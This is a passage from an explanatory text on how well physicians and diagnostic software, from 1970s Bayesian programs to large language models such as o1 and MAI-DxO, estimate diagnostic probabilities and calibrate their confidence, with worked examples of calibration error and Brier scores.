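In 2013 Meyer and colleagues gave 118 American general internists four written cases, two easier and two harder. Each case came in four stages: the history, the physical examination, general test results and a definitive test. After each stage the physicians listed up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. They diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence was 7.2 for the easier cases and 6.4 for the harder.

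If a confidence rating of 6.4 means 64%, the physicians were overconfident by 58 percentage points on the harder cases and by 17 on the easier ones. Some may have meant only "fairly sure" by a 6. However they read the scale, they were much less accurate on the harder cases but only slightly less confident. More confident physicians also asked for fewer additional tests, so those who were confidently wrong were less likely to order a test that might have corrected them. In Harvard RMF's *Bold and Wrong*, Meyer doubts that anyone has taught physicians to assess their own performance in this way.

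Physicians can also doubt diagnoses that are correct. For *Do physicians know when their diagnoses are correct?*, Friedman, Gatti and colleagues (2005) wrote detailed summaries of 36 difficult cases and gave nine to each of 72 senior medical students, 72 senior residents (physicians in specialist training) and 72 faculty internists. An answer counted as correct if the true diagnosis appeared anywhere on the participant's list. The researchers measured confidence by asking participants how likely they were to seek help with the case.

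*You think the diagnosis is correct* (Today's Hospitalist, 2005) reports that residents were correct in 44% of cases and faculty in 50%. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published percentages, and rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Group | Confidence matched correctness | Confident but wrong | Doubtful but right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 78% | 6% | 17% |
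| Residents | 63% | 15% | 22% |
| Faculty | 64% | 13% | 23% |

All three groups doubted a correct diagnosis more often than they trusted a wrong one. The students judged themselves best, but only because, according to Friedman, the cases were too hard for them and they knew it. The faculty's 64% is not much better than the 50% they would expect if they decided by coin toss whether to feel confident. But their confidence was somewhat informative, since the figures imply that they were right about two-thirds of the time when they felt no need for help and a little under 40% of the time when they wanted it.

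Asking physicians whether they would seek help probably exaggerates their underconfidence, because a careful physician who is 80% sure may still want to look something up. But the question suited Friedman's purpose of working out when decision support software should offer advice. If the software advised only on request, the faculty would not ask about roughly a quarter of their wrong diagnoses. If it always offered advice, it would often interrupt physicians who were right, and Friedman worried that some would then abandon a correct diagnosis.

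### How hard cases can exaggerate overconfidence

Meyer's and Friedman's cases were much harder than most of what a physician sees in a day, and choosing hard cases can make well-calibrated physicians look overconfident. Suppose that of every 100 patients with a certain set of findings, 80 have disease A and 20 have disease B. A physician who always diagnoses A with 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated. But a researcher looking for a hard case will tend to pick one of the 20 patients with disease B, because those are the ones physicians get wrong. Every physician in the experiment then wrongly answers A with 80% confidence, and the researcher reports 80 percentage points of overconfidence.

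A physician also cannot be underconfident about a wrong answer, so when nearly all the answers to a case are wrong, almost any confidence counts as overconfidence.

Two of Meyer's four cases were very hard, and they have a large effect on the average. If the confidence ratings are read as percentages, the physicians were overconfident by about 37 points overall. If only one case in ten had been hard, the figure would have been about 21 points. Psychologists have found a similar pattern in many other tasks and call the tendency to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones the hard-easy effect.

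Lakhlifi, Kouzy and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians’ metacognition in medical decision-making*, designed an experiment to reduce this problem. They gave 60 short descriptions of patients with acute headache to 52 general practitioners, emergency physicians and neurologists in France. For each patient, the physician decided whether to investigate within 24 hours or wait. Half the descriptions contained at least one "red flag", such as fever, a stiff neck or a very sudden onset, which made the case urgent under official guidelines. The physicians then rated their confidence on a slider from deciding at random, which the researchers counted as 50%, to total confidence, counted as 100%.

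The physicians made the right decision 78.6% of the time, and their average confidence was 87.5%. They were therefore overconfident by 8.9 points, far less than in Meyer's study, although 46 of the 52 were overconfident to some degree. Their confidence also differed between right and wrong decisions:

| What the patient needed | What the physician decided | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent investigation | Urgent (right) | 89.0% |
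| No urgent investigation | Not urgent (right) | 87.7% |
| Urgent investigation | Not urgent (wrong) | 84.2% |
| No urgent investigation | Urgent (wrong) | 81.7% |

For the typical physician, the gap in confidence between right and wrong decisions was 4 points. The researchers also calculated the M-ratio, which compares how well a person's confidence separates right from wrong decisions with how well it could, given how good the decisions are. A ratio of 1 means confidence reflects all the information behind the decisions, and 0 means it reflects none. The physicians averaged 0.60, about the same as people who judge their own answers in laboratory tests of perception.

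Lakhlifi and colleagues conclude that physicians have relatively good insight into their accuracy. That seems a fair description of what the physicians could sense, but it may not help much in practice. Few colleagues would treat a physician's "84% sure" differently from "89% sure", and the researchers question whether such small differences change what physicians do. Physicians were also more confident when they wrongly delayed an urgent investigation than when they ordered one needlessly, though the delay is usually the more dangerous mistake.

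The study also supports Meyer's main finding. For the typical case description with either no red flags or at least two, about 87% of physicians decided correctly. With exactly one red flag, 58% did, yet confidence was about the same. Physicians who made more mistakes were no less confident, and seniority made no clear difference. So average overconfidence is much lower with a larger and fairer set of cases, but physicians still seem to have trouble recognizing which cases are hard.

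At the end, each physician estimated how many of the 60 decisions were right. Lakhlifi and colleagues report that these estimates were about 10 points too low on average, so the same physicians were overconfident about single cases but underconfident about their overall record. This result needs checking because the paper also gives a median estimate of 83.3%, which is higher than the physicians' actual accuracy.

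### Estimating the probability of a disease

Physicians deciding whether to test or treat need to estimate the probability of a particular disease, which is not quite the same as confidence in their own diagnosis. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) asked 553 American primary care practitioners to estimate such probabilities. Most were physicians, and about half were still in training. In one scenario, a 43-year-old woman has atypical chest pain, a normal electrocardiogram and no risk factors. The practitioners estimated her probability of cardiac ischaemia, in which too little blood reaches the heart muscle, before and after an exercise stress test.

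| | Median estimate | Range supported by evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 10% | 1% to 4.4% |
| After a positive result | 70% | 2% to 11% |
| After a negative result | 5% | 0.4% to 2.5% |

Moving from 10% to 70% multiplies the odds by 21, but a positive stress test should multiply them by only 2.0 to 2.7, its likelihood ratio. A practitioner who started at 10% and interpreted the test correctly would have ended at about 20%. That is still too high because the starting estimate was too high, but most of the error came from greatly overestimating the strength of the test's evidence. After a positive result, 78% of the practitioners said they would treat the woman for ischaemia.

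In the pneumonia scenario, most of the error was present before any X-ray. The practitioners initially put the probability of pneumonia at 80%, when the evidence supported 25% to 42%. After a negative X-ray they still put it at 50%, when the evidence supported 10% to 19%, so they were underconfident that the patient didn't have pneumonia rather than overconfident in a diagnosis.

A simpler question involved no patient case: if a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%, how likely is a person with a positive result to have the disease? The median answer was 95%, but the correct answer is 2%, because about 50 healthy people test positive for each person who has the disease.

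One participant objected that estimating probabilities "isn't how you do medicine", and a physician could perhaps act sensibly without being able to estimate the probability of a disease. Many of the practitioners also worked in academic medicine, where patients are often sicker, so their high estimates may partly reflect the patients they saw. But the problem also appears outside American teaching hospitals. Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024), in *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, put similar scenarios to 414 family physicians in Istanbul, who overestimated the probability of disease in all six. Their median answer to the simpler question was also 95%. They came closest on COVID-19 after a positive test, estimating 99% when the evidence supported 95%. Ataç and colleagues attribute this to the health ministry's up-to-date information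 about the disease.

### Why calibration is hard to learn

Good calibration, like reliable intuition, depends on feedback. Zwaan and Hautz (2019), in *Bridging the gap between uncertainty, confidence and diagnostic accuracy*, note that emergency physicians often do not learn when their diagnosis changes after the patient is admitted or goes home.

Clinicians who hear nothing more about a diagnosis tend to act as if it had been confirmed, as Aiyer and colleagues point out. Suppose a physician makes 100 diagnoses with 90% confidence, and 20 of them are wrong. If the physician hears about only ten of the mistakes and assumes the other 90 diagnoses were right, 90% will seem like exactly the right level of confidence. Years of practice under these conditions would not improve the physician's calibration.

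Physicians can also become more confident without becoming more accurate. The Oxford review describes research in which clinicians grew more confident when they received additional information about a patient, even though the information had no diagnostic value.

Several experiments have supplied the missing feedback. In *The Effect of Performance Standards and Medical Experience on Diagnostic Calibration Accuracy* (Nederhand, Tabbers and colleagues, 2018), some medical students and specialists saw the correct diagnosis after each of three practice cases. On three new cases, both the students and the specialists who had seen the answers were better calibrated than those who had not.

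Those cases were fairly easy, however. In *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) ran much the same experiment with 12 harder cases and 69 residents in general practice, who scored 42% on average. Half of the residents saw the correct diagnosis after each case, but they were no better calibrated than the other half. On the cases they diagnosed correctly, they were more underconfident than the residents who received no feedback. Seeing their mistakes may have lowered their confidence in all their diagnoses, including the correct ones.

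Kuhn and colleagues suspect that the earlier success had a similar cause. People who learn that they are nearly always right can be well calibrated by giving a high rating every time. Like the hypothetical Dr Adams, whose confidence never varied, they don't need to judge individual cases.

Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, tested whether adding an explanation to feedback would improve calibration more than only telling interns whether they were right. They recruited 125 Dutch medical interns to diagnose 20 chest X-rays. One group received no feedback, another learned only whether each answer was right, and a third also learned how to recognise the correct diagnosis. All three groups then diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback.

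| Feedback during practice | Correct on new X-rays | Average confidence (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 5.7 |
| Right or wrong | 65% | 6.4 |
| Right or wrong, with an explanation | 68% | 6.4 |

Interns who received no feedback were somewhat overconfident, while the confidence of the other two groups roughly matched their accuracy. Feedback raised confidence, but it raised accuracy more, so the interns seem mainly to have become better at reading X-rays. Staal and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the interns also became better at judging their own accuracy. Feedback did not strengthen the link between confidence and accuracy on the difficult X-rays, though the test included only two of them.

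Feedback can improve diagnosis, so it is worth giving, but little evidence shows that it teaches physicians to recognise their mistakes on hard cases. Specific instructions may do more. In research that Aiyer and colleagues describe, clinicians became more accurate and better calibrated when told to consider alternative diagnoses, whereas general advice to reflect and educational courses did not seem to help. Consulting others may also help. In the review's only study of group decisions, a panel of clinicians from several disciplines was more confident and better calibrated than a single clinician.

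## How diagnostic systems produce a ranked list of diagnoses

A physician who is unsure of a diagnosis can consult software, which usually returns a ranked list. In the invented list for the man with indigestion, acute coronary syndrome came fourth because it had the fourth-highest probability, but not all real systems rank diagnoses that way. Some calculate a probability for each disease, some award points for how well the patient fits a description of it, and large language models write the list as text. The meaning of a diagnosis's rank therefore depends on the method.

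### Multiplying probabilities

In the early 1970s the surgeon F. T. de Dombal and his colleagues in Leeds built a program for patients with acute abdominal pain. They counted how often each symptom and sign had occurred among past patients with each of seven conditions, such as appendicitis and pancreatitis. For a new patient, the program applied Bayes' rule. For each condition, it started with the share of past patients who had that condition. It multiplied that by the share of those patients who had the new patient's first finding, then by the share who had the second, and so on. Finally, it scaled the seven results to add up to 100%.

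This is the calculation for three conditions and two findings, with invented figures:

| | Non-specific pain | Appendicitis | Gallbladder inflammation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of past patients | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Of these, share with pain in the lower right | 20% | 70% | 5% |
| Of these, share with rebound tenderness (pain when the hand lifts off) | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Product | 0.012 | 0.126 | 0.0015 |
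| Probability | 9% | 90% | 1% |

Appendicitis moves from second place to first. The system ranks the diagnoses by their calculated probabilities, and anyone with the table can check the ranking by hand.

As with likelihood ratios, the multiplication counts evidence twice when findings overlap. If tense abdominal muscles always accompanied rebound tenderness, the program would multiply by the same row again and raise appendicitis from 90% to 98%. This would make the leading probability too high but leave the order of the diagnoses unchanged. The program also assumes that the patient has one of its seven conditions, so a patient with another disease still gets seven probabilities that add up to 100%.

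In 1972 de Dombal's team reported a trial of a diagnostic program with 304 patients. The program's top diagnosis was correct for 91.8% of them, compared with 79.6% for the most senior clinician who saw each patient. Even so, few hospitals adopted such programs. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) mentions similar programs for kidney disease, pathology and trauma, and attributes their limited use largely to the work of collecting the probabilities. A program covering seven conditions and 40 findings needs 280 frequencies, which one hospital could count. One covering 500 diseases and 3,500 findings would need 1.75 million, and many of those diseases are too rare for any hospital to count.

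### Scoring disease profiles

INTERNIST-1, the Pittsburgh program based on Jack Myers's explanations, covered about 500 diseases by using expert judgement instead of counts. Each disease had a profile that listed its findings and rated how strongly each one suggests the disease and how often patients with the disease have it. Each finding also had a rating for how much it needs an explanation, which would be high for coughing up blood and low for a mild headache.

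The program scored a disease by adding points for each of the patient's findings that the disease would explain, with more points for the most suggestive ones. It subtracted points for findings that the disease usually causes but the patient did not have, and for findings that the patient had but the disease would not explain. For example, a disease might get 40 points for jaundice and 10 for itching, lose 15 because it usually causes fever and the patient has none, and lose 20 because it does not explain the blood in the patient's stool, for a total of 15.

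These totals rank diseases by how well each one fits the patient's findings. They are not probabilities, so a disease with 60 points is not necessarily twice as probable as one with 30, and a physician cannot compare 60 points with a treatment threshold. Because a patient can have two diseases at once, the program compared the leading disease only with others that would explain much the same findings, and it asked further questions to distinguish between them.

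In 1982, Miller, Pople and Myers tested INTERNIST-1 on 19 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with 43 diagnoses in total. The program found 25, the physicians who had treated the patients found 28, and the experts who discussed the cases in the journal found 35.

DXplain, which Massachusetts General Hospital developed in the 1980s, also scores profiles, but it accounts for how common each disease is and lists common and rare diseases separately. The disease at the top of the rare list may therefore be much less likely than one halfway down the common list.

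### Writing the list as text

A large language model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each from those likely to come next. The probabilities it calculates are for words rather than diagnoses. "Acute coronary syndrome" may be likely to come first in a list for a man with chest discomfort because it is the most probable diagnosis, or because medical writers often put the most dangerous possibility first. In the invented table, chest pain with no specific cause was four times as probable as acute coronary syndrome. A model that copied the writers' habit would mislead anyone who assumed its list was ranked by probability.

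Physicians can ask a language model to order its list by probability and add percentages. The model generates those percentages the same way it generates the rest of its text, so someone has to check them against outcomes (see the next section). Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1-preview from 2024, write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and may compare each diagnosis with the findings as they go. This can improve the list, but the model still doesn't use a fixed table of frequencies, and the same question can produce a different order the next time. The main advantage of language models is that they can read ordinary notes and name almost any disease without anyone first compiling a table or a profile.

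In an early large test, Google ran its medical model AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) on more than 300 clinicopathological conferences, which are detailed accounts of puzzling cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes with the confirmed diagnosis. According to NEJM Journal Watch, AMIE listed the correct diagnosis more often than unaided physicians, even though it saw only the history of the illness and they also saw test results. McDuff and colleagues, who ran the test, reported that the correct diagnosis was among the model's top 10 in 59% of cases, compared with 34% for the physicians.

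### o1-preview compared with physicians

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) made a much broader comparison. They gave o1-preview five sets of written cases and gave its successor, o1, the records of real emergency patients.

The first set of cases came from 143 of the journal's conferences. o1-preview's list included the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of cases and put it first in 52%. The list included a diagnosis that was correct, very close or potentially helpful in 97.9% of cases. On 70 cases that other researchers had already given to GPT-4, o1-preview named the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 88.6%, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4. It also chose the right next test in 87.5% of the cases where choosing one made sense.

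o1-preview was correct on 79.8% of the cases published before its training data ended and 73.5% of those published afterward, a difference that could easily be chance. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the computer scientist Gustavo Carneiro says this makes it unlikely, though still possible, that the model did well because it had seen the published cases in training.

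The next 20 cases, from a teaching programme, tested how well each answer explained its clinical reasoning, on a ten-point scale. The model earned full marks on 78 of 80 answers, GPT-4 on 47 of 80, attending physicians (fully qualified specialists) on 28 of 80, and residents on 16 of 72. But the model's lists did not include significantly more of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous ones a physician must consider when the patient first arrives. Including those diagnoses may be the most important function of a list for someone like the man with indigestion.

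Two more sets came from earlier trials in which some physicians used GPT-4 and others used only conventional resources. One set tested decisions about what to do next for five patients, and the other tested diagnosis in six unpublished cases. The table gives median scores.

| | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Physicians with GPT-4 | Physicians with conventional resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management (5 cases) | 89% | 42% | 41% | 34% |
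| Diagnosis (6 cases) | 97% | 92% | 76% | 74% |

The model's lead in management was far too large to be due to chance. In diagnosis, its lead over the physicians fell just short of statistical significance, and its lead over GPT-4 was negligible.

The last written set reused the five scenarios from Morgan and colleagues' study of practitioners' probability estimates. On these scenarios, o1-preview was only slightly better than GPT-4. Its estimates varied much less than the practitioners', and it was far more accurate about the woman with chest pain after her stress test.

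The emergency experiment is the most convincing of the six, because the models and physicians worked from the same records and the graders did not know whose lists they were reading. The records came from 76 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. At three points in each patient's visit, o1, GPT-4o and two attending physicians each gave a differential diagnosis, and two other attending physicians graded the lists. One grader could not tell whether a list came from a person or a machine 84% of the time, and the other 94% of the time. The table shows how often o1 and the physicians named the exact diagnosis or a very close one.

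| Stage of the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 led the better physician by nine patients, and on admission it led by two. The differences were significant only at the first two stages.

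Carneiro points out that the task was to give a second opinion from written records, not to treat patients. The physicians could not see or examine the patients, so they lacked the unwritten cues that some hunches depend on. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, also writing for the Science Media Centre, objects that the paper does not analyse which patients o1 got wrong. If its errors were concentrated among older people or those with unusual symptoms, for example, the average would not show it.

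### Points for long answers

The 89% score for management became the study's best-known result, but the blogger allenlimd argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the scoring rewarded long answers. One question, about a patient with unexplained weight loss, offered 19 points across 22 items and deducted none for unnecessary or wrong tests. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earned one point, the same as asking whether the patient had enough food. A model that listed everything would therefore outscore a physician who named only the few tests that mattered.

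The tests that o1-preview proposed for cases from the journal's conferences show the same problem. For a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, it suggested more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, and four specialist consultations. The graders rated this plan "helpful", one step below the top mark, although a real patient would have had to undergo the tests and someone would have had to pay for them.

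The conference diagnoses had a similar weakness, because the researchers set no limit on the length of the list. In 101 of the cases, according to allenlimd, o1-preview's first diagnosis was correct 66.3% of the time, and one of its first ten was correct 81.2%. Any ranked list will show some gap like this, and the extra diagnoses may help a physician who had not thought of them, but a top-10 score is weak evidence of how well a model ranks its suggestions.

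Long answers probably do not explain the whole lead in management, though. GPT-4 also tends to write at length, and it scored only 42% under the same rules. A further difficulty is that in five of the six experiments the physicians' results came from earlier studies, so different people may have graded them by slightly different standards. (The blog post also says that those physicians had different cases, but in both sets of cases in the first table above they had the same ones.)

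The post downplays o1's lead at triage, arguing that no decision in an emergency department depends on the first list alone. This seems too dismissive. Even a slight suspicion can justify a test, as it did for the man with indigestion, but a diagnosis can't prompt a test if nobody has thought of it.

### Why almost every list can fail

About two weeks before Brodeur's results appeared, Arya Rao and colleagues published a study in *JAMA Network Open* that seems to contradict them. They tested 21 language models on 29 published cases in stages, giving the patient's age, sex and symptoms first and adding examination findings and laboratory results later. Medical students marked the answers. The models failed on more than 80% of the differential diagnoses but on fewer than 40% of the final diagnoses. *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a press release from the researchers' hospital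 group, Mass General Brigham, reports a better result for the final diagnoses, with more than 90% correct once the models had all the information.

Much of the conflict seems to come from what counts as a failure, and the study's overall score offers a way to check. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes this score as the area of a polygon whose corners represent a model's accuracy in five kinds of task, one of which is differential diagnosis. If the area is a share of the largest possible one, a model with accuracy x on differentials and perfect accuracy on everything else would score

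(3 + 2x) / 5

With an accuracy of 20% on differential diagnoses, a model could score at most 68%. GPT-5 and Grok 4, the best models in the study, scored 78%, which requires an accuracy of at least 45%, so they must have got a good deal right even in lists that counted as failures.

A strict grading rule can greatly lower a model's score. Suppose a good list for some patient contains five diagnoses, and a model has an independent 70% chance of including each one. A grader who requires all five would pass the model only 17% of the time. Brodeur's graders checked only whether the list included the patient's actual diagnosis, and the same model would pass that test 70% of the time.

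Brodeur's measure is more relevant to a physician who wants one good idea from a second opinion. If the physician plans to rule out only the diagnoses on the list, a more complete list is needed. The two studies differ little on completeness, since o1-preview did no better than physicians at including the diagnoses that nobody should miss.

Reasoning may explain some of the remaining difference. Brodeur and colleagues used models that reason before they answer, and allenlimd notes that they set the reasoning effort to high. Rao's 21 models included Gemini 1.5 Flash, which doesn't reason before it answers, and some newer models can run with reasoning switched off. Without reasoning, a model's list is closer to a first impression, which can easily be wrong in a hard case.

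Rao's explanation is that the models struggle at the start of a case, when they have little information. This may be true of many of them, but o1 also had very little information at triage and still named the right diagnosis or a close one for two-thirds of the patients.

### Revising the list as results arrive

In both studies, the researchers decided what information the model would see. A physician has to decide what to ask and which tests to order, and the list of diagnoses changes with each answer. Microsoft built its MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) to work this way.

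To test it, Nori and colleagues turned 304 of the journal's conferences into interactive cases. Each begins with two or three sentences about the patient. The physician or AI system can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a single diagnosis. A separate language model has the full case and reveals only the information requested. If the published case does not mention a test that is ordered, this model generates a plausible result, because a missing result could hint that the test was the wrong one to order. Another model grades the final diagnosis, and the researchers estimate the cost of the visits and tests.

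MAI-DxO makes one language model play five roles. The first keeps a list of the three most probable diagnoses and revises their probabilities after each finding. The second picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between these diagnoses, and the third looks for evidence against the leading one. The fourth watches costs, and the fifth checks for errors. The system commits to a diagnosis when its certainty passes a set level.

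Nori and colleagues describe the revisions as Bayesian, but the method only loosely resembles de Dombal's. His program calculated each probability from counted patients, while MAI-DxO's language model writes its own estimates. MAI-DxO's list starts with the diagnosis that has the highest estimated probability, so its order has a clearer meaning than the order of an ordinary chatbot's list, but it is only as reliable as the model's estimates.

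One patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, suspected a harmful reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. When MAI-DxO directed it, the same model considered poisons in the hospital from the start and asked the patient about hand sanitiser. The patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed the diagnosis, at a total cost of $795.

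The table shows the 2025 results. The AI systems attempted all 304 cases, and the physicians attempted the most recent 56.

| | Correct diagnosis | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 with several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

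This test does not give credit for long lists. An answer that adds an unrelated diagnosis to the correct one counts as wrong, so the complaint about Brodeur's scoring does not apply. With no budget limit, MAI-DxO cut o3's costs by 40%, but the 3-point gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. Weaker models gained more accuracy. The largest improvement in the table was 29 points, from replacing GPT-4o with o3 without any orchestration.

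The comparison was harsh on the physicians. Seventeen of the 21 worked in primary care and the other four were hospital generalists, although specialists would normally take over many such patients. Nori and colleagues also barred them from using search engines, language models or other outside sources, partly because the answers were online. The physicians spent an average of 12 minutes on each case, and the best of them got 41% right. The test included no patients who were healthy or had harmless complaints, so it could not show how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a serious disease in someone who did not have one.

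The peer-reviewed version, which *Science* published in October 2026, addressed some of these problems. Some physicians could now use textbooks and online references, and the researchers added a set of more typical cases from an emergency department. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the main results.

| | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
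| Complex cases, physicians without references | 83% | 22% |
| Complex cases, physicians with references | 83% | 36% |
| Emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

With references, the physicians scored 14 points higher, so the 2025 comparison had understated what they could do in practice. The gap was also smaller on the emergency cases, at 33 points, which suggests that a system would have less of an advantage in ordinary work than on the journal's puzzles. The gap is still large, but the physicians were again generalists working alone, and nobody has shown how MAI-DxO compares with a team that includes the right specialist.

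A case from the new paper shows what the structured roles can add to a newer model. 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a patient with weak legs, repeated falls, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 alone concentrated on nerve disease and ended with a vague explanation involving several causes. MAI-DxO connected the gum and tooth problems to the patient's earlier stomach bypass and low-fruit diet, ordered a vitamin C test, and correctly diagnosed scurvy.

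Even so, much of the improvement again came from better underlying models, according to *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), which reports the best results with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If that pattern continues, results from o1-preview or GPT-4 will understate what current systems can do.

Other recent scores are less informative about ranked lists. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports that a model named Darwin answered every question correctly on MedQA, a set of medical examination questions. Those questions are multiple choice, so the model only has to pick from a list the examiner wrote.

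Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, where researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who see the patients independently. EconoTimes reports that the company has not given a start date.

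## How a system puts a confidence level on a diagnosis, and whether the number is right

MAI-DxO stops ordering tests once its confidence in a diagnosis passes a set level. If it is overconfident, it will stop too early, and a physician who sees "90%" beside a diagnosis may also stop testing too soon. Systems produce these numbers in several ways, each with its own weaknesses.

### Where the number comes from

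Many systems that read medical images are classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of diagnoses. A classifier gives each diagnosis a score and then turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

probability of a diagnosis = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all the diagnoses

Scores of 3, 1 and 0, for example, become 84%, 11% and 4%. The formula guarantees that the results are positive and add up to 100% (apart from rounding), but it doesn't ensure that they are well calibrated. Modern neural networks tend to be overconfident.

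A large language model applies the same formula to tokens, the words and parts of words that make up its text. If the model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, the probability of that letter is a reasonable measure of confidence. A diagnosis in free text usually takes several tokens, and there is no obvious way to combine their probabilities. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", which it wrote as five tokens. The first token, "Ant", was very uncertain, but the other four were almost certain to follow it, so the average over all five was 75%. Multiplying the five probabilities would have given a much lower figure. But multiplication also tends to give long names lower figures, and it understates confidence in a diagnosis when the model splits its probability between two names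 for it, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction".

*Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* (Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues, 2026) tested token probabilities on lists of diagnoses that GPT-4 and two other early models had written for 392 published cases. A small separate model scored how predictable each diagnosis was from the case description. The correct diagnosis was more predictable than the average wrong one in about nine out of ten lists, but it did not reliably score higher than the top-scoring wrong one, which is the comparison a physician would care about. The overall AUC was 0.67.

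The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is, but the number it gives depends partly on how the question is worded. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, had GPT-4o divide 100% among the four options of each exam question. It was underconfident, getting 74% right with an average confidence of 63%. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, asked GPT-4o for an answer and a single confidence figure. There it was overconfident, getting 78% right with an average confidence of 91%. The two studies also used different exam questions, which may explain some of the difference.

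Another method is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often each answer comes up. If 15 of 20 answers are pneumonia, the confidence is 75%. This works only if the model's answers vary when it has little basis for a diagnosis. Ren and colleagues give the example of a patient whose only symptom is a fever. A model may repeatedly answer "flu" because flu is so common, which would put the confidence close to 100% even though the fever could have many causes.

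### Room for other diseases, and for more than one

Softmax divides 100% among the diagnoses on the list, even if the patient has none of them. A language model has the same problem when its instructions require percentages that add up to 100. *DDx-TRACE* (2026) tested 13 models on brain and spine imaging cases. The models requested scans one at a time and, after each one, listed four diagnoses with probabilities adding up to 1. The format had no entry for "something else", so a model had to divide all its confidence among its four diagnoses even if all of them were unlikely.

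The researchers scored each final list by adding up the probability on correct or reasonable diagnoses and subtracting the probability on the rest. GPT-5.4 scored 0.18, meaning it put about 59% of its probability on correct or reasonable diagnoses and 41% on others. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest at 0.53, with about 77% on correct or reasonable diagnoses, and the average model scored −0.05, with a little under half. The scores show how much confidence the models placed on diagnoses that did not fit, but they do not measure calibration. Some of that confidence might have gone to "none of these" if the format had allowed it.

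The remedy is to include an entry for everything else, like the 14% in the invented list for the man with indigestion. That percentage also has to come from data. It is right if 14% of similar patients turn out to have something that is not on the list.

Some patients have two diseases at once. Suppose an elderly woman who is short of breath has a 70% probability of pneumonia and a 60% probability of heart failure. The probabilities add up to 130% because at least 30% of such patients have both diseases. A softmax list cannot show this, because its probabilities must add up to 100%. The system needs a separate probability for each disease, or one for each combination (pneumonia alone, heart failure alone, both, neither). Separate probabilities are usually more convenient, because each disease has its own treatment threshold.

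Overlapping diagnoses cause a similar problem. A heart attack is one kind of acute coronary syndrome, so if a list gives 10% to the syndrome and 15% to a heart attack, at least one figure must be wrong.

### Two ways to score confidence

Expected calibration error measures how far confidence is from accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, often ten groups of equal width, and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right:

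expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The Brier score looks at each answer separately. It counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Lower is better for both. Suppose a system gives 100 diagnoses, 50 with 90% confidence and 50 with 60%.

| | Right | Gap between confidence and accuracy | Sum of squared errors |
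|---|---|---|---|
| 50 answers at 90% | 35 (70%) | 0.20 | 35 × 0.1² + 15 × 0.9² = 12.5 |
| 50 answers at 60% | 30 (60%) | 0 | 30 × 0.4² + 20 × 0.6² = 12.0 |

The expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10, and the Brier score is 24.5 / 100 = 0.245.

The system's Brier score of 0.245 is poor, barely better than the 0.25 it would have received for giving every answer a confidence of 50%. It was right 65 times in 100, and giving every answer a confidence of 65% would have produced a score of about 0.228. By this measure, its actual confidence levels were less useful than a constant 65%, even though the answers it gave with 90% confidence were right more often than those it gave with 60%.

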